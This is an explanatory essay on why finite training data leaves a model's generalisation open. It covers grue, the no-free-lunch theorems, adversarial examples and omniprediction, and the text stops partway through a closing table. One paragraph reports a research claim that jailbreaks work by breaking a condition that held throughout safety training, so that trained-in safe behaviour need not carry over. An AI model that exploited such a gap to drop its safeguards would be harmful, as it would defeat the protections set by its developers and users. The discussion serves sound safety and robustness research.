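# Why a fixed dataset does not settle how a model should generalise, and how to supply what is missing

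## What it means for data to leave generalisation open

Machine learning gets a computer to follow a rule that nobody has written out. In supervised learning, its most common form, people collect examples that each pair an input (a photograph, a patient's record) with a label (the name of an animal, a diagnosis). A training procedure, or learner, searches a large family of rules for one whose outputs match the labels. This rule is the trained model. People use it on inputs that have no label yet, and its behaviour on those inputs is its generalisation.

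A finite set of examples nearly always fits more than one rule. These rules agree on every recorded case but disagree elsewhere, so we cannot tell from the examples alone which rule people wanted. Philosophers have argued about this since the eighteenth century. It is also a practical problem for anyone training a model, who needs to judge whether the dataset determines the behaviour they want.

### Four rules and a thousand examples

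Suppose a training set contains 500 red squares labelled 1 and 500 blue circles labelled 0. A feature is any property of an input that a model can respond to, whether or not people notice it. These inputs have only two features, colour and shape, and four rules based on them reproduce all 1,000 labels.

| Output 1 if the item is... | Red square | Blue circle | Red circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
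| red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red and square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red or square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These are candidate rules, meaning that each fits the training data about as well as any other rule does. Given the same thousand examples, someone who sorts factory parts by paint wants the rule "red", while someone who sorts them by mould wants "square".

Another million red squares and blue circles would not remove a single row. One red circle with the label 1 removes "square" and "red and square", and one blue square with the label 0 then removes "red or square". Had the two labels come out differently, a different row would have survived, but always exactly one, because the four rows give the four possible pairs of answers to those two cases. (This assumes correct labels. A single mistake on the red circle would pick out the wrong rule with just as much finality.)

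The usual check on a trained model is a held-out test. Before training, the developer sets aside some examples at random, say 200 of the thousand, and afterwards measures the model's accuracy on them. This catches one kind of bad rule. A model that had stored the 800 training items by serial number, and output 0 for anything else, would score 100% in training and about 50% on the held-out items. But all four rules in the table score 100% on both. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that test error is only a stand-in for error over the whole population of cases, and that treating the two as the same can hide noise in the test set, repeated use of the same test data, and a change in the distribution of cases. The last of these is the problem with the red squares. The held-out items come from the training distribution, the source of the recorded examples, which contains no red circles,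 but the deployment distribution, the cases the model will be used on, may contain many.

Yet a learner returns some rule. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one rule when several fit the data, and this bias can come from unexpected places. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 when the total is positive. Suppose red and square are coded as +1, blue and circle as −1, and every weight starts at zero. Colour and shape always have the same value in the training data, so the standard procedure of adjusting the weights in small steps gives both the same weight *w*. A red circle then scores *w* − *w* = 0, and so does a blue square. The model's answer for both depends on whether the programmer wrote "greater than zero", which yields "red and square", or "at least zero", which yields "red or square". If the programmer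 had coded shape as +2 and −2, shape would have outweighed colour and the model would have learned "square", so even a choice of units can change the rule.

### Underspecification in symbols

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this situation its standard definition. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the family of predictors $f$ from which a training pipeline can choose, and let $P$ be the training distribution. A loss function $\ell$ scores each mistake. The risk of a predictor is its average loss on cases from $P$:

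$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the subset of $\mathcal{F}$ whose members have about the lowest risk attainable. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. Since it compares them only by their risk on $P$, it cannot distinguish between them, even when one of them is the rule that people want.

In the example, $P$ puts probability one half on red squares and one half on blue circles. If each mistake counts as 1, all four rules have $R_P = 0$ and so belong to $\mathcal{F}^*$. Now suppose the wanted rule is "red" and the deployment distribution $Q$ contains the four kinds of item in equal shares. Then $R_Q$ is 0 for "red", 1/4 for "red and square" and for "red or square", and 1/2 for "square", the same as random guessing.

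Two neural networks with different weights can compute the same outputs everywhere, and then it doesn't matter which one training produces. A large $\mathcal{F}^*$ is a problem only if its members behave differently in deployment, and we use "underspecified" here in that narrower sense. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in working systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and clinical prediction.

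The definition describes the whole pipeline, and the data are only one part of it. If we restrict $\mathcal{F}$ to rules on colour alone, only one rule fits the same thousand examples. This settles how the model generalises, but it is risky. If the wanted rule was "square", the family no longer contains it, and *Mathematics of Data Science* notes that under such a mismatch the best predictor in the family cannot recover the truth even with infinite data. The training data would not reveal the mismatch, because "red" makes no errors there.

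### Three gaps, and what more data does to each

A dataset can fail to determine the intended behaviour for three different reasons, described below. People tend to respond to all three by collecting more data from the same source, which solves one of the problems, has no effect on another, and makes the third worse.

**Too few examples.** In a small sample, irrelevant features line up with the labels by luck. Suppose items also come in two sizes, and size has nothing to do with the label. The chance that "large" matches the label in every one of *n* examples is 1 in 2ⁿ: 1 in 16 for four examples, less than 1 in 1,000 for ten. More data disposes of coincidences like this quickly, and learning theory puts a number on how quickly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, cite a standard result for empirical risk minimisation, the method that picks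 whichever member of $\mathcal{F}$ makes the fewest errors in training. For a finite family, its expected risk exceeds that of the best member by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}$$

Two binary features allow 16 possible rules, so the excess is at most about 0.037 with 1,000 examples and 0.0037 with 100,000.

Some researchers use sample size to control underspecification in general. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer, compares models trained with and without added constraints. It uses smaller training sets to represent greater underspecification, drawing 300 different sets at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 cases, from a pool of 68,345. This design is sensible for studying the effects of chance in sampling, but it would not reproduce the ambiguity in the red squares example, which is as large with a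 million examples as with two.

**Missing kinds of case.** The red circles are absent because the source never produces them. The bound above still holds, and all four rules satisfy it, because it concerns risk on $P$ and red circles have probability zero under $P$. D'Amour and colleagues call this a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference meaning that some combination of relevant features has probability zero in training.

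The difference between an absent kind of case and a scarce one is a matter of degree. If one item in 10,000 were a red circle, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about nine times in ten, and the developer could not then tell this source from one with no red circles. A sample of 30,000 would contain at least one about 95% of the time. Collecting more data from the same source therefore helps when a kind of case is merely rare, but the rarer it is, the more data is needed. Real inputs also have far more than two features. Thirty two-valued features make over a billion combinations, of which a million examples can cover less than 0.1%. Every practical dataset therefore lacks some kinds of case, and most of these gaps are harmless, because the candidate rules agree there or because the model will never receive such inputs.

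The missing cases need not be odd objects. They can simply lie in the future, as in a small model of an epidemic that D'Amour and colleagues work through. In it, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and *D* is the average number of days for which they stay infectious. With *I* people infected and *S* still susceptible in a population of *N*,

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}$$

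Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. The early counts determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.5 and *D* = 5 grows at 0.3 a day, and so does one with β = 0.35 and *D* = 20. Infections peak at about 23% of the population at once in the first case and about 58% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues plot a pair of such curves whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude, and show that the forecast depends on the arbitrary starting value of *D* in the fitting procedure. More careful counting in the early weeks would not help. Epidemiologists instead use studies of the virus in patients to inform *D* and surveys of who meets whom to inform β.

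**A shortcut that fits the training data better than the wanted rule.** A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but fails in the intended use. Suppose the wanted rule is "square", and the camera misreads the shape of one item in ten but always gets the colour right. If colour predicts the label perfectly in training, "red" has a training risk of 0 and "square" has a training risk of 0.1. More data then makes a learner that minimises errors more likely to reject "square". With ten examples, "square" has a 35% chance of making no errors and remaining a candidate. With a thousand, it makes about a hundred errors and the learner will reject it. If colour has no connection with the label in deployment, "red" is wrong half the time, whereas "square" would have been wrong only a tenth of the time.

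D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, because the wanted rule is not in $\mathcal{F}^*$ at all. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, sometimes using information that the photograph does not contain, so the best possible predictor on those photographs had to use the ink. The ink would be missing in the clinic, where the model's output is supposed to help the doctor make that judgement. Strictly, such a dataset settles how to generalise, but wrongly for the model's purpose, and a developer who looks only for ties among candidate rules will not notice the problem.

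### Goodman's riddle

In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Nelson Goodman challenged the idea that careful people can avoid this problem by generalising in the natural way. Scorzato restates his example in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before some future time *t*₀, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before *t*₀. Every emerald observed so far is green and, since *t*₀ has not arrived, also grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements predict different colours for emeralds that nobody observes before *t*₀.

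Two centuries before Goodman, David Hume asked what justifies any expectation that past regularities will continue. Scorzato stresses that Goodman asked a different question. Even if people may extrapolate patterns without proof, why do they consider it legitimate to extrapolate the green pattern but not the grue pattern?

Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a date by arguing that this depends on which words one starts with. If "bleen" means blue if observed before *t*₀ and green otherwise, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" has to mention *t*₀ to define "green", so "green" looks contrived to that speaker.

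The red squares example has the same structure as grue. Suppose an item "matches" if it is a red square or a blue circle, so every item in training matches. Someone with words for colour and matching but not for shape would have to define "square" as "red if the item matches, and blue if it does not". To them, "square" would be a grue-like rule, with matching in place of *t*₀. Someone with words for shape and matching but not for colour would find "red" just as artificial. But both rules are sensible here, and either could be the right one.

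Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, apply the riddle to AI safety training. For any condition *E* that holds throughout training but stops holding afterwards, we can call a response "saferous" if it is safe while *E* holds or dangerous when *E* does not. A developer who trains a system on safe responses has therefore also trained it on saferous ones. They suggest that most jailbreaks, the prompts that get a language model to drop its safeguards, work by making such a condition stop holding.

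Scorzato reports that no solution to the riddle is widely accepted, and proposes one based on which quantities people can measure directly. Anyone who looks at an emerald after *t*₀ can rule out grue, but the riddle shows that the earlier observations could not have done so without some prior view about which descriptions to take seriously.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems express the same point mathematically. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version that anyone can check by counting. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible labels, and the learner has seen the correct labels of *m* inputs. Then exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions agree with those labels. At any unseen input, these functions divide evenly, with $k^{n-m-1}$ of them giving each possible label. With two colours and two shapes, *n* = 4, *k* = 2 and *m* = 2, so four functions remain, which are the rows of the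 first table. Two of them give 1 for a red circle and two give 0.

To get from this count to the claim that no learner is better than another, we also have to average over all the rules that might be correct, weighting each equally. The next table has a row for each rule a learner might return and a column for each rule that might be correct. Each entry is the share of mistakes on the two unseen kinds of item.

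| Rule returned | Truth: red | Truth: square | Truth: red and square | Truth: red or square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| square | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| red and square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| red or square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Every row averages one half, so on average every learner is only as accurate as a coin flip on inputs it has not seen. Wolpert and Schaffer proved general versions of this in the 1990s, and Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

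Experience with earlier tasks helps a learner only if it already assumes that tasks resemble one another. With that assumption, if colour was the answer in the last nine sorting tasks, it seems reasonable to bet on colour in the tenth. Ebtekar and colleagues show that without it, the same counting argument applies to whole tasks, with each task treated as a single input and its correct function as the label. Among all the ways of assigning functions to tasks that fit the nine solved ones, every possible function for the tenth appears equally often. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards short programs as the starting assumption.

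Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the theorems but reject Wolpert's reading of them. Part of their objection concerns the last column of the table. Giving every truth the same weight amounts to assuming that the seen cases carry no information about the unseen ones, and so that learning is impossible, even though it may look neutral. All learners are equally useless in such a world, but nobody has given a reason to think that ours is one. A weaker statement still holds without the uniform average. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. Every purely data-driven learner therefore has an inductive bias, and none is best everywhere.

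They also reply that many standard algorithms are not purely data-driven. Empirical risk minimisation takes two inputs, the data and a family $\mathcal{F}$ that the user has to supply. They call $\mathcal{F}$ the model, meaning the stated assumption rather than the trained result. It only makes sense to judge the method relative to this model, not across every possible world. By the bound given earlier, it does well relative to the model, provided that the examples are independent draws from one fixed source. Under the same conditions, the opposite method, which picks the rule with the *most* training errors, converges on the worst member of $\mathcal{F}$. They say it would be "an aberration" to call the two methods equally justified.

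This seems right as an answer to the sceptic, but it gives less help to the person with the thousand examples. If the family contains all 16 rules on colour and shape, the guarantee holds whichever of the four candidates empirical risk minimisation returns. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention in passing that the method needs "some arbitrary rule for breaking ties", and here that rule alone determines which of the four is chosen. A narrower family removes the tie, but the bound depends only on how many rules the family contains, not on which ones.

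Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, using arithmetic that wraps round at 19. The data are *f*(4) = 4, *f*(8) = 8 and *f*(11) = 11. Nearly everyone guesses *f*(*x*) = *x*, which belongs to the family of straight lines and gives *f*(0) = 0. The function *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) fits the data equally well but gives *f*(0) = 9. It belongs to a family of cubics with exactly as many members as the straight lines, 361, so the learning-theory advice to choose a small family does not favour either function.

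Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that their justification is relative to the model. The choice of model needs its own justification, which may rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions. They expect that tracing these reasons back will quite soon lead outside machine learning to ordinary knowledge of the subject, such as what a dermatologist knows about ink. They also concede that their account fits deep learning, the training of large neural networks, less well, because there the method is hard to separate from the model. A statistician who fits a straight line has written the assumption down, so a colleague can dispute it. In a large network, the assumption is spread over the architecture, the starting weights and the training schedule, and nobody has stated it in a form that lets a reader predict what the network will do with a red circle.

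## State the use, because it decides which features matter

A developer who cannot read the assumptions inside a large network can still write down its use, meaning the decisions its outputs serve, how bad its errors would be, and the distribution of inputs it will receive in deployment. The thousand red squares and blue circles came with none of this, and without it nobody can say whether colour or shape matters.

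A red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape, but the objects themselves provide no measure of overall similarity that would show which resemblance is closer. Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, published a proof of this in 1969.

### Any two objects are equally similar

The proof is a count of the predicates that two objects share. A predicate here is any way of dividing *n* distinct objects into those that have some property and those that lack it. Each object can fall on either side, so there are 2ⁿ predicates. If two of the objects must both have the property, the other *n* − 2 can still fall on either side, so 2ⁿ⁻² predicates are true of both. This number is the same for every pair. The result is called the "ugly duckling theorem", after Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling has as much in common with a swan as two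 swans have with each other.

With the four kinds of item, *n* = 4, so there are 16 predicates and every pair of kinds shares four of them. A red square and a red circle share "red", "red or square", "red or circle" and the trivial predicate that is true of everything. A red square and a blue circle also share four: "red or circle", "square or blue", the trivial predicate, and "matches", the grue-like word for being either a red square or a blue circle.

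Nobody would normally count "square or blue" as a resemblance, but excluding it means giving it a weight of zero, and we need some basis for choosing the weights. The red circle belongs with the red square if only "red" counts, and with the blue circle if only "circle" counts. Nelson Goodman, whose riddle about grue raised the same difficulty for predictions, argued in 1972 that similarity is always similarity in some respect, and that the importance of a respect changes with context and interest. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin later illustrated this with plums and lawnmowers, which both weigh less than 10,000 kg, take up space and cannot hear well.

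The weights might come from human nature. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recalls the philosopher W. V. Quine's suggestion that green things strike us as alike because noticing green helped our ancestors survive, whereas noticing grue would not have. This reasonably explains why people share a sense of similarity. But it also implies that this sense was shaped by what our ancestors used it for, so it may not suit a different use, such as reading X-rays.

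Subject knowledge might also decide which features matter. Li (2023) argues in *Machines Learn Better with Better Data Ontology* that the categories we use to turn the world into data should agree with what we know about the phenomenon, and draws examples from climate science. This rules out many silly predicates, as does the bias towards short programs that Ebtekar and colleagues favour, but neither chooses between "red" and "square". Even if capable learners all converge on the same features, as some researchers expect, a customer who sorts by paint still needs a different rule from one who sorts by mould.

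### Measuring relevance

We can make "this feature matters" precise by asking what it would cost to do without the feature. Let *V* be the feature, let *Z* be everything else that the model receives, and let *a* be a rule that chooses an action from the available information. For a loss ℓ and a deployment distribution *Q*, the relevance of *V* is the rise in the lowest achievable expected loss when we withhold *V*:

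$$\mathrm{Rel}(V;\ell,Q)=\min_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Y,a(Z))]-\min_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Y,a(Z,V))]$$

Decision theorists would call this the value of the information in *V*. It is never negative, because we can always choose a rule that ignores *V*. It is zero when knowing *V* would never lead to a better action.

The formula includes *Q* as well as ℓ, and the red squares show why it must. Suppose the wanted rule is "red". On the training distribution, colour and shape carry the same information, so a model can do without either one and still make no errors. Both therefore have a relevance of zero. If all four kinds of item are equally common in deployment, a model without colour can do no better than guess, so the relevance of colour rises to 1/2 while that of shape stays at zero. Estimating relevance from the training data would make both features seem dispensable.

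An example with mushrooms makes the role of ℓ easier to see. Suppose that 2% of mushrooms with a certain trait, such as a ring on the stem, are poisonous, and 0.1% of those without it. For someone who means to eat them, the loss is 1,000 for eating a poisonous mushroom and 5 for discarding an edible one. The expected losses are as follows.

| Mushroom | Chance of poison | Cost of eating | Cost of discarding |
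|---|---|---|---|
| without the trait | 0.1% | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| with the trait | 2% | 20.00 | 4.90 |

Eating is the better choice when 1,000*p* is less than 5(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of poison. This holds when *p* is below 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. The trait moves a mushroom across this threshold, so the eater should look for it. A cataloguer who has to label each mushroom "edible" or "poisonous", and for whom the two mistakes are equally bad, has a threshold of 50%. Both 0.1% and 2% are far below that, so the cataloguer writes "edible" either way and the trait is irrelevant.

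The trait's relevance to the eater depends on how common the trait is. If one mushroom in ten has it, an eater who cannot see it does best to eat everything, at an average loss of 2.90 per mushroom. Seeing the trait lowers the loss to 1.39, so its relevance is 1.51. If one mushroom in a hundred has the trait, its relevance is about 0.15. Relevance peaks at 3.16 when about 21% of mushrooms have the trait, then falls, reaching zero when they all do.

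A held-out test that counts errors would badly mislead the eater. If one mushroom in ten has the trait, calling every mushroom edible is right 99.7% of the time. Calling only the mushrooms with the trait poisonous is right 90.1% of the time, because nearly all of them are in fact edible. Yet the eater loses less than half as much by following this less accurate rule. A developer who trains for accuracy has adopted the cataloguer's use without saying so.

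### Features that people cannot see

A person can see the trait in the mushroom example, but image classifiers often respond to patterns that no person can see. Researchers found this through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Buckner cites a picture of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after an invisible change. Many researchers took such errors for a malfunction, like memorising noise.

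In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that the alteration changes real evidence. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small, deliberate change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training a network for accuracy does not discourage it from using such features. On their account, the altered panda picture contains a pattern that is associated with gibbons in ordinary photographs.

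To test this, they built training sets in which only non-robust features matched the labels. They first trained an ordinary network on photographs. For each training photograph, they then chose a target class, adjusted the pixels slightly until the network assigned the photograph to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the result might look like a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

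They chose the target classes in two ways. In one version each photograph got a random target, so what a person could see was almost unrelated to the label. In the other, every photograph of a given class got the same wrong target, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". In this second version the visible features predicted the training labels well, but a network that had learned from them would call every test dog a cat and score close to 0%. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images, for CIFAR-10 and for a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection.

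| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered photographs, fixed wrong targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the strongest evidence. The networks could have relied on the visible features, which fitted the training labels, yet to a large extent they learned the invisible patterns. This row also answers an objection by Gabriel Goh, who showed that the small alterations in the random version could bring some visible features back into agreement with the labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the fixed version controls for this, because its visible features go with the wrong class and are too robust for a small alteration to reverse.

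Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network merely copies the old one through the altered pictures. Engstrom and colleagues agree that it copies the old network but reject his conclusion. If the old network had relied on quirks unrelated to real photographs, a copy of those quirks would have failed on real photographs too.

Some adversarial examples are still malfunctions. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the experiment and then looked for alterations that fool one network without changing any feature of the data. To identify them, they tested whether an alteration also affected other networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When they slightly shifted, rotated or recoloured the pictures, alterations from a standard attack kept their effect about 95% of the time. When they designed alterations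 to fool only one network, about 86% of the pictures went back to their original label after the same treatment. Better engineering could in principle remove the blind spots of a single network, but it would not by itself remove a feature that predicts the label.

Non-robust features can be worth having for someone who sorts holiday photographs from familiar cameras, with nobody trying to fool the sorter. Buckner notes that accuracy on natural images fell when Ilyas and colleagues removed these features from the training data. For a face-recognition lock they are a liability, because some people will try to fool it to get in. However, *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unmodified test images on which models trained to resist alterations outperform standard models, which suggests that non-robust features can mislead even when there is no attacker, as in the holiday case.

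### Real features and artefacts

Asking which features are real does not remove the need to state the use, because some features are not clearly real or unreal. Buckner takes up this question and adds a category between signal and noise, the artefact, which comes partly from the scene and partly from the instrument. A lens flare in a photograph is an example. It helps to predict where the light source is, so it is not noise, but it is not an object in the scene, and its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light source.

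His most instructive example comes from signal processing, where engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Near a sudden jump the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. For a step from 0 to 1 volt, the approximation peaks at about 1.09 volts however many waves the engineer adds. An engineer can use the overshoot to find when the voltage jumped, but one who uses the peak to find how high it went will get an answer about 9% too large.

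Buckner concludes that whether something is an artefact can depend on the purpose of the investigation. He does not think people should dismiss a feature just because they cannot perceive it. Some birds see colour contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us, and those contrasts may explain which mate a bird chooses. A network might also pick up patterns across a whole protein that help predict how it folds. In such cases, he suggests testing whether very different methods find the same feature and whether changing it changes anything else. The second test suits a drug designer, who wants to control the folding and not just predict it.

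In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran something close to the first test. They built training sets containing only robust or only non-robust features, and used them for ordinary classification and for three methods that learn from images without labels. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each method had learned, compared with the same method trained on the full images. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept 79% of their usefulness under the least favourable method, while non-robust features kept only 31%. Li and colleagues infer that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

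Their numbers are good evidence about transfer. If a developer plans to reuse what a network has learned for tasks not yet chosen, features that survive a change of method are the safer choice. The numbers give weaker support for calling the other features "not real", because a feature that helps only with classification is still relevant to someone who only wants to classify.

### When a model ignores too much

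A developer who makes a model ignore every small change to its input, as a precaution, still has to state the model's use, because calling a change "small" is a judgement of similarity, and all such judgements depend on the use. The standard method for making a model ignore small changes is adversarial training, which alters each training image in the most damaging way within some limit and teaches the network to give the original label anyway.

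Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use two altered photographs of a goldfinch to show what happens when the judgement is wrong. In one, faint random noise covers the picture but the bird is still plain to see. In the other, a pineapple has replaced the bird. Both alterations are the same size by the usual measure of distance, which adds up the squared changes to the pixels. A model that ignores all changes of that size will call the pineapple a goldfinch.

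Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their program took a digit, found the closest training image of a different digit, and copied over just enough of the difference to change which digit the image looked like. Changing 20 pixels turned one "3" into a "5". They also edited 50 digits by hand, then showed altered and unaltered digits to 40 people. They then tested models on the images that people agreed had become a different digit. On those with few altered pixels, an ordinary network gave the new digit 80% of the time. Five networks with defences against adversarial examples did so 27% to 58% of the time.

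One of the models they tested came with a correct mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, would not alter the model's answer. The hand-edited digits stay within that limit. On these, the model's answers matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as random guesses would, because the model kept its original answer, as the proof guaranteed, when the edits had changed the right one.

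The developers could not have found this problem with the ordinary MNIST test. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that tidy datasets contain features that are too robust. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and small changes to the image barely affect that number, but no one reads digits that way.

To solve the problem, a better measure of distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could label a new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. This is Watanabe's difficulty applied to pixels, and it means the developer cannot find the right measure first and then learn the task from it.

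### Choosing what to vary

Developers more often specify what a model should ignore through augmentation, adding altered copies of the training examples. In supervised learning, the copies keep the original label. If a developer adds a blue copy of every red square, labelled 1, and a red copy of every blue circle, labelled 0, then only "square" still fits the data. This is right for a customer who sorts by mould, but if the customer sorts by paint, all thousand added labels are wrong.

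The choice is easier to overlook in contrastive learning, which uses no labels. The developer makes two altered versions of each image and trains an encoder network to give both versions nearly the same internal description, while keeping the descriptions of different images apart. Later, other people train small classifiers on these descriptions for their own tasks. The alterations therefore largely determine which differences the encoder ignores, and the developer chooses them before any of these tasks exist.

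Write *g*(*x*) for the encoder's description of image *x*, and *T* for an alteration. If training succeeds completely, then

$$g(T(x)) = g(x)$$

and any classifier *h* that works from the description must give *h*(*g*(*T*(*x*))) = *h*(*g*(*x*)). When *T* includes recolouring, a red circle and a blue circle have the same description. A customer who sorts by mould gains from this. There are 16 possible rules on colour and shape but only four on shape alone, and a classifier that never sees colour needs fewer labelled examples to find the right one. A customer who sorts by paint gets a classifier that is right half the time if the colours are equally common, and no amount of labelled data will improve it, because the information is gone. Real encoders ignore such changes only approximately, so the damage is usually partial.

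Whether an encoder should ignore rotation also depends on the use. An encoder for identifying buildings in satellite pictures should ignore it, since north need not be at the top, but one for reading handwritten digits should not, because half a turn makes a 6 into a 9. Ignoring two kinds of alteration can also cause a failure that ignoring either one alone would not. On an upright traffic light, either colour or position is enough to identify the lit lamp. An encoder that ignores colour can still use position, and one that ignores rotation can still use colour, but one that ignores both cannot distinguish stop from go.

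Tramèr and colleagues tried augmentation as a remedy for models that ignore too much. They added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training on MNIST, because these don't change which digit an image shows. The models then agreed with people more often about the altered digits. But those trained to resist large changes in brightness still did worse than a network with no defences, because the augmentation did not undo the harm of training them to ignore changes that matter.

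### One predictor for many losses

The developer probably does not need to know the costs before training, although the argument so far has assumed so. The eater and the cataloguer disagree about what to do with a mushroom, but they agree on how likely it is to be poisonous. If the model reports that probability, each of them can apply their own threshold afterwards without retraining it. Someone stocking a shop, for whom a poisoning costs 100,000, can use the same model with a threshold of 0.005% and will reject every mushroom in the table.

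In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) turn this idea into a theorem. One of their medical examples is the chance that a patient is infectious, which bears on whether to go for a stroll and on whether to work in a nursing home, two decisions with very different risks. An omnipredictor is a single predictor *f* that serves a whole family of losses. Each loss ℓ in the family has a simple adjustment $k_\ell$ that depends only on the prediction, and acting on $k_\ell(f(x))$ gives a loss almost as low as that of the best rule in some comparison class $\mathcal{C}$. The true probability would allow this for every loss, but in general nobody can learn it from a sample. They show that something weaker and learnable is enough, provided that the losses are convex (roughly, that the penalty never grows more slowly as the action gets further from the ideal) and do not change too steeply.

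Ordinary calibration is not enough. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 20% turn out positive. When one mushroom in ten has the trait, 0.29% of all mushrooms are poisonous. A predictor that outputs 0.29% for every mushroom is perfectly calibrated, but an eater who relies on it will eat everything and lose the 1.51 per mushroom that the trait was worth.

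Gopalan and colleagues therefore require multicalibration, which other researchers introduced to protect minority groups from unfair predictions. The predictor must also be calibrated within every group in a large collection. In the version Gopalan and colleagues use, each function in $\mathcal{C}$ may have at most a small covariance with the outcome among cases that receive the same prediction. If $\mathcal{C}$ includes the trait, the constant predictor fails this condition. A predictor that outputs 2% for cases with the trait and 0.1% for cases without it passes, and it works for the eater, the cataloguer and the shop.

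This is a good reply, and it narrows the claim of this section. A developer who can train a multicalibrated predictor does not need to know the exact losses from mistakes, but still needs some knowledge of them. The covariance between trait and poison in the constant predictor's single group is 0.1 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.0029, or about 0.0017. A developer who allowed covariances of up to 0.01, which sounds strict, would accept the constant predictor. That would be harmless for the cataloguer but not for the eater, who can lose 1,000 from a mistake. The developer therefore has to know roughly how large the losses may be before deciding how much covariance to allow.

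The form of the prediction matters too. Gopalan and colleagues describe a quantity that is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise lies anywhere between 0.8 and 1 with equal probability. The best single guess is the mean, 0.54, if the penalty is the squared error, and the median, 0.83, if it is the absolute error. (They print the mean as 0.45, apparently with the digits swapped.) Neither number can be worked out from the other, so a model that reports only the mean is unsuitable for some uses, such as minimising absolute error. They also show that their theorem has limits, because multicalibration for $\mathcal{C}$ need not suffice if the losses are not convex, or if the comparison class includes rules that apply a cut-off to functions in $\mathcal{C}$. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) notes that using multicalibration takes a great many samples, and describes later work that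 relies on weaker conditions.

A more serious limit is that the guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplied the data, and for groups within it that the developer included in the collection. The predictor that reports 0.1% and 2% still works in a forest where half the mushrooms have the trait, as long as those two rates stay the same. Suppose a second forest contains a poisonous species without the trait, so that 3% of the trait-free mushrooms there are poisonous. The predictor still reports 0.1% for them. The eater therefore eats the trait-free mushrooms at an expected loss of 30 each, when discarding them would have given an expected loss of 4.85. No choice of threshold would help, because the reported probability is wrong.

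In the red squares example, the training data contains no red circles, so a predictor could give them any probability and still pass every calibration test on the training distribution. Omniprediction lets the developer choose the loss function later, but the developer still has to establish first where people will use the model.

### What to write down

A statement of the use should be specific enough that someone could check a proposed rule against it and find the rule wrong. For the mushroom eater, it might read like this.

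| What to state | The eater's answer |
|---|---|
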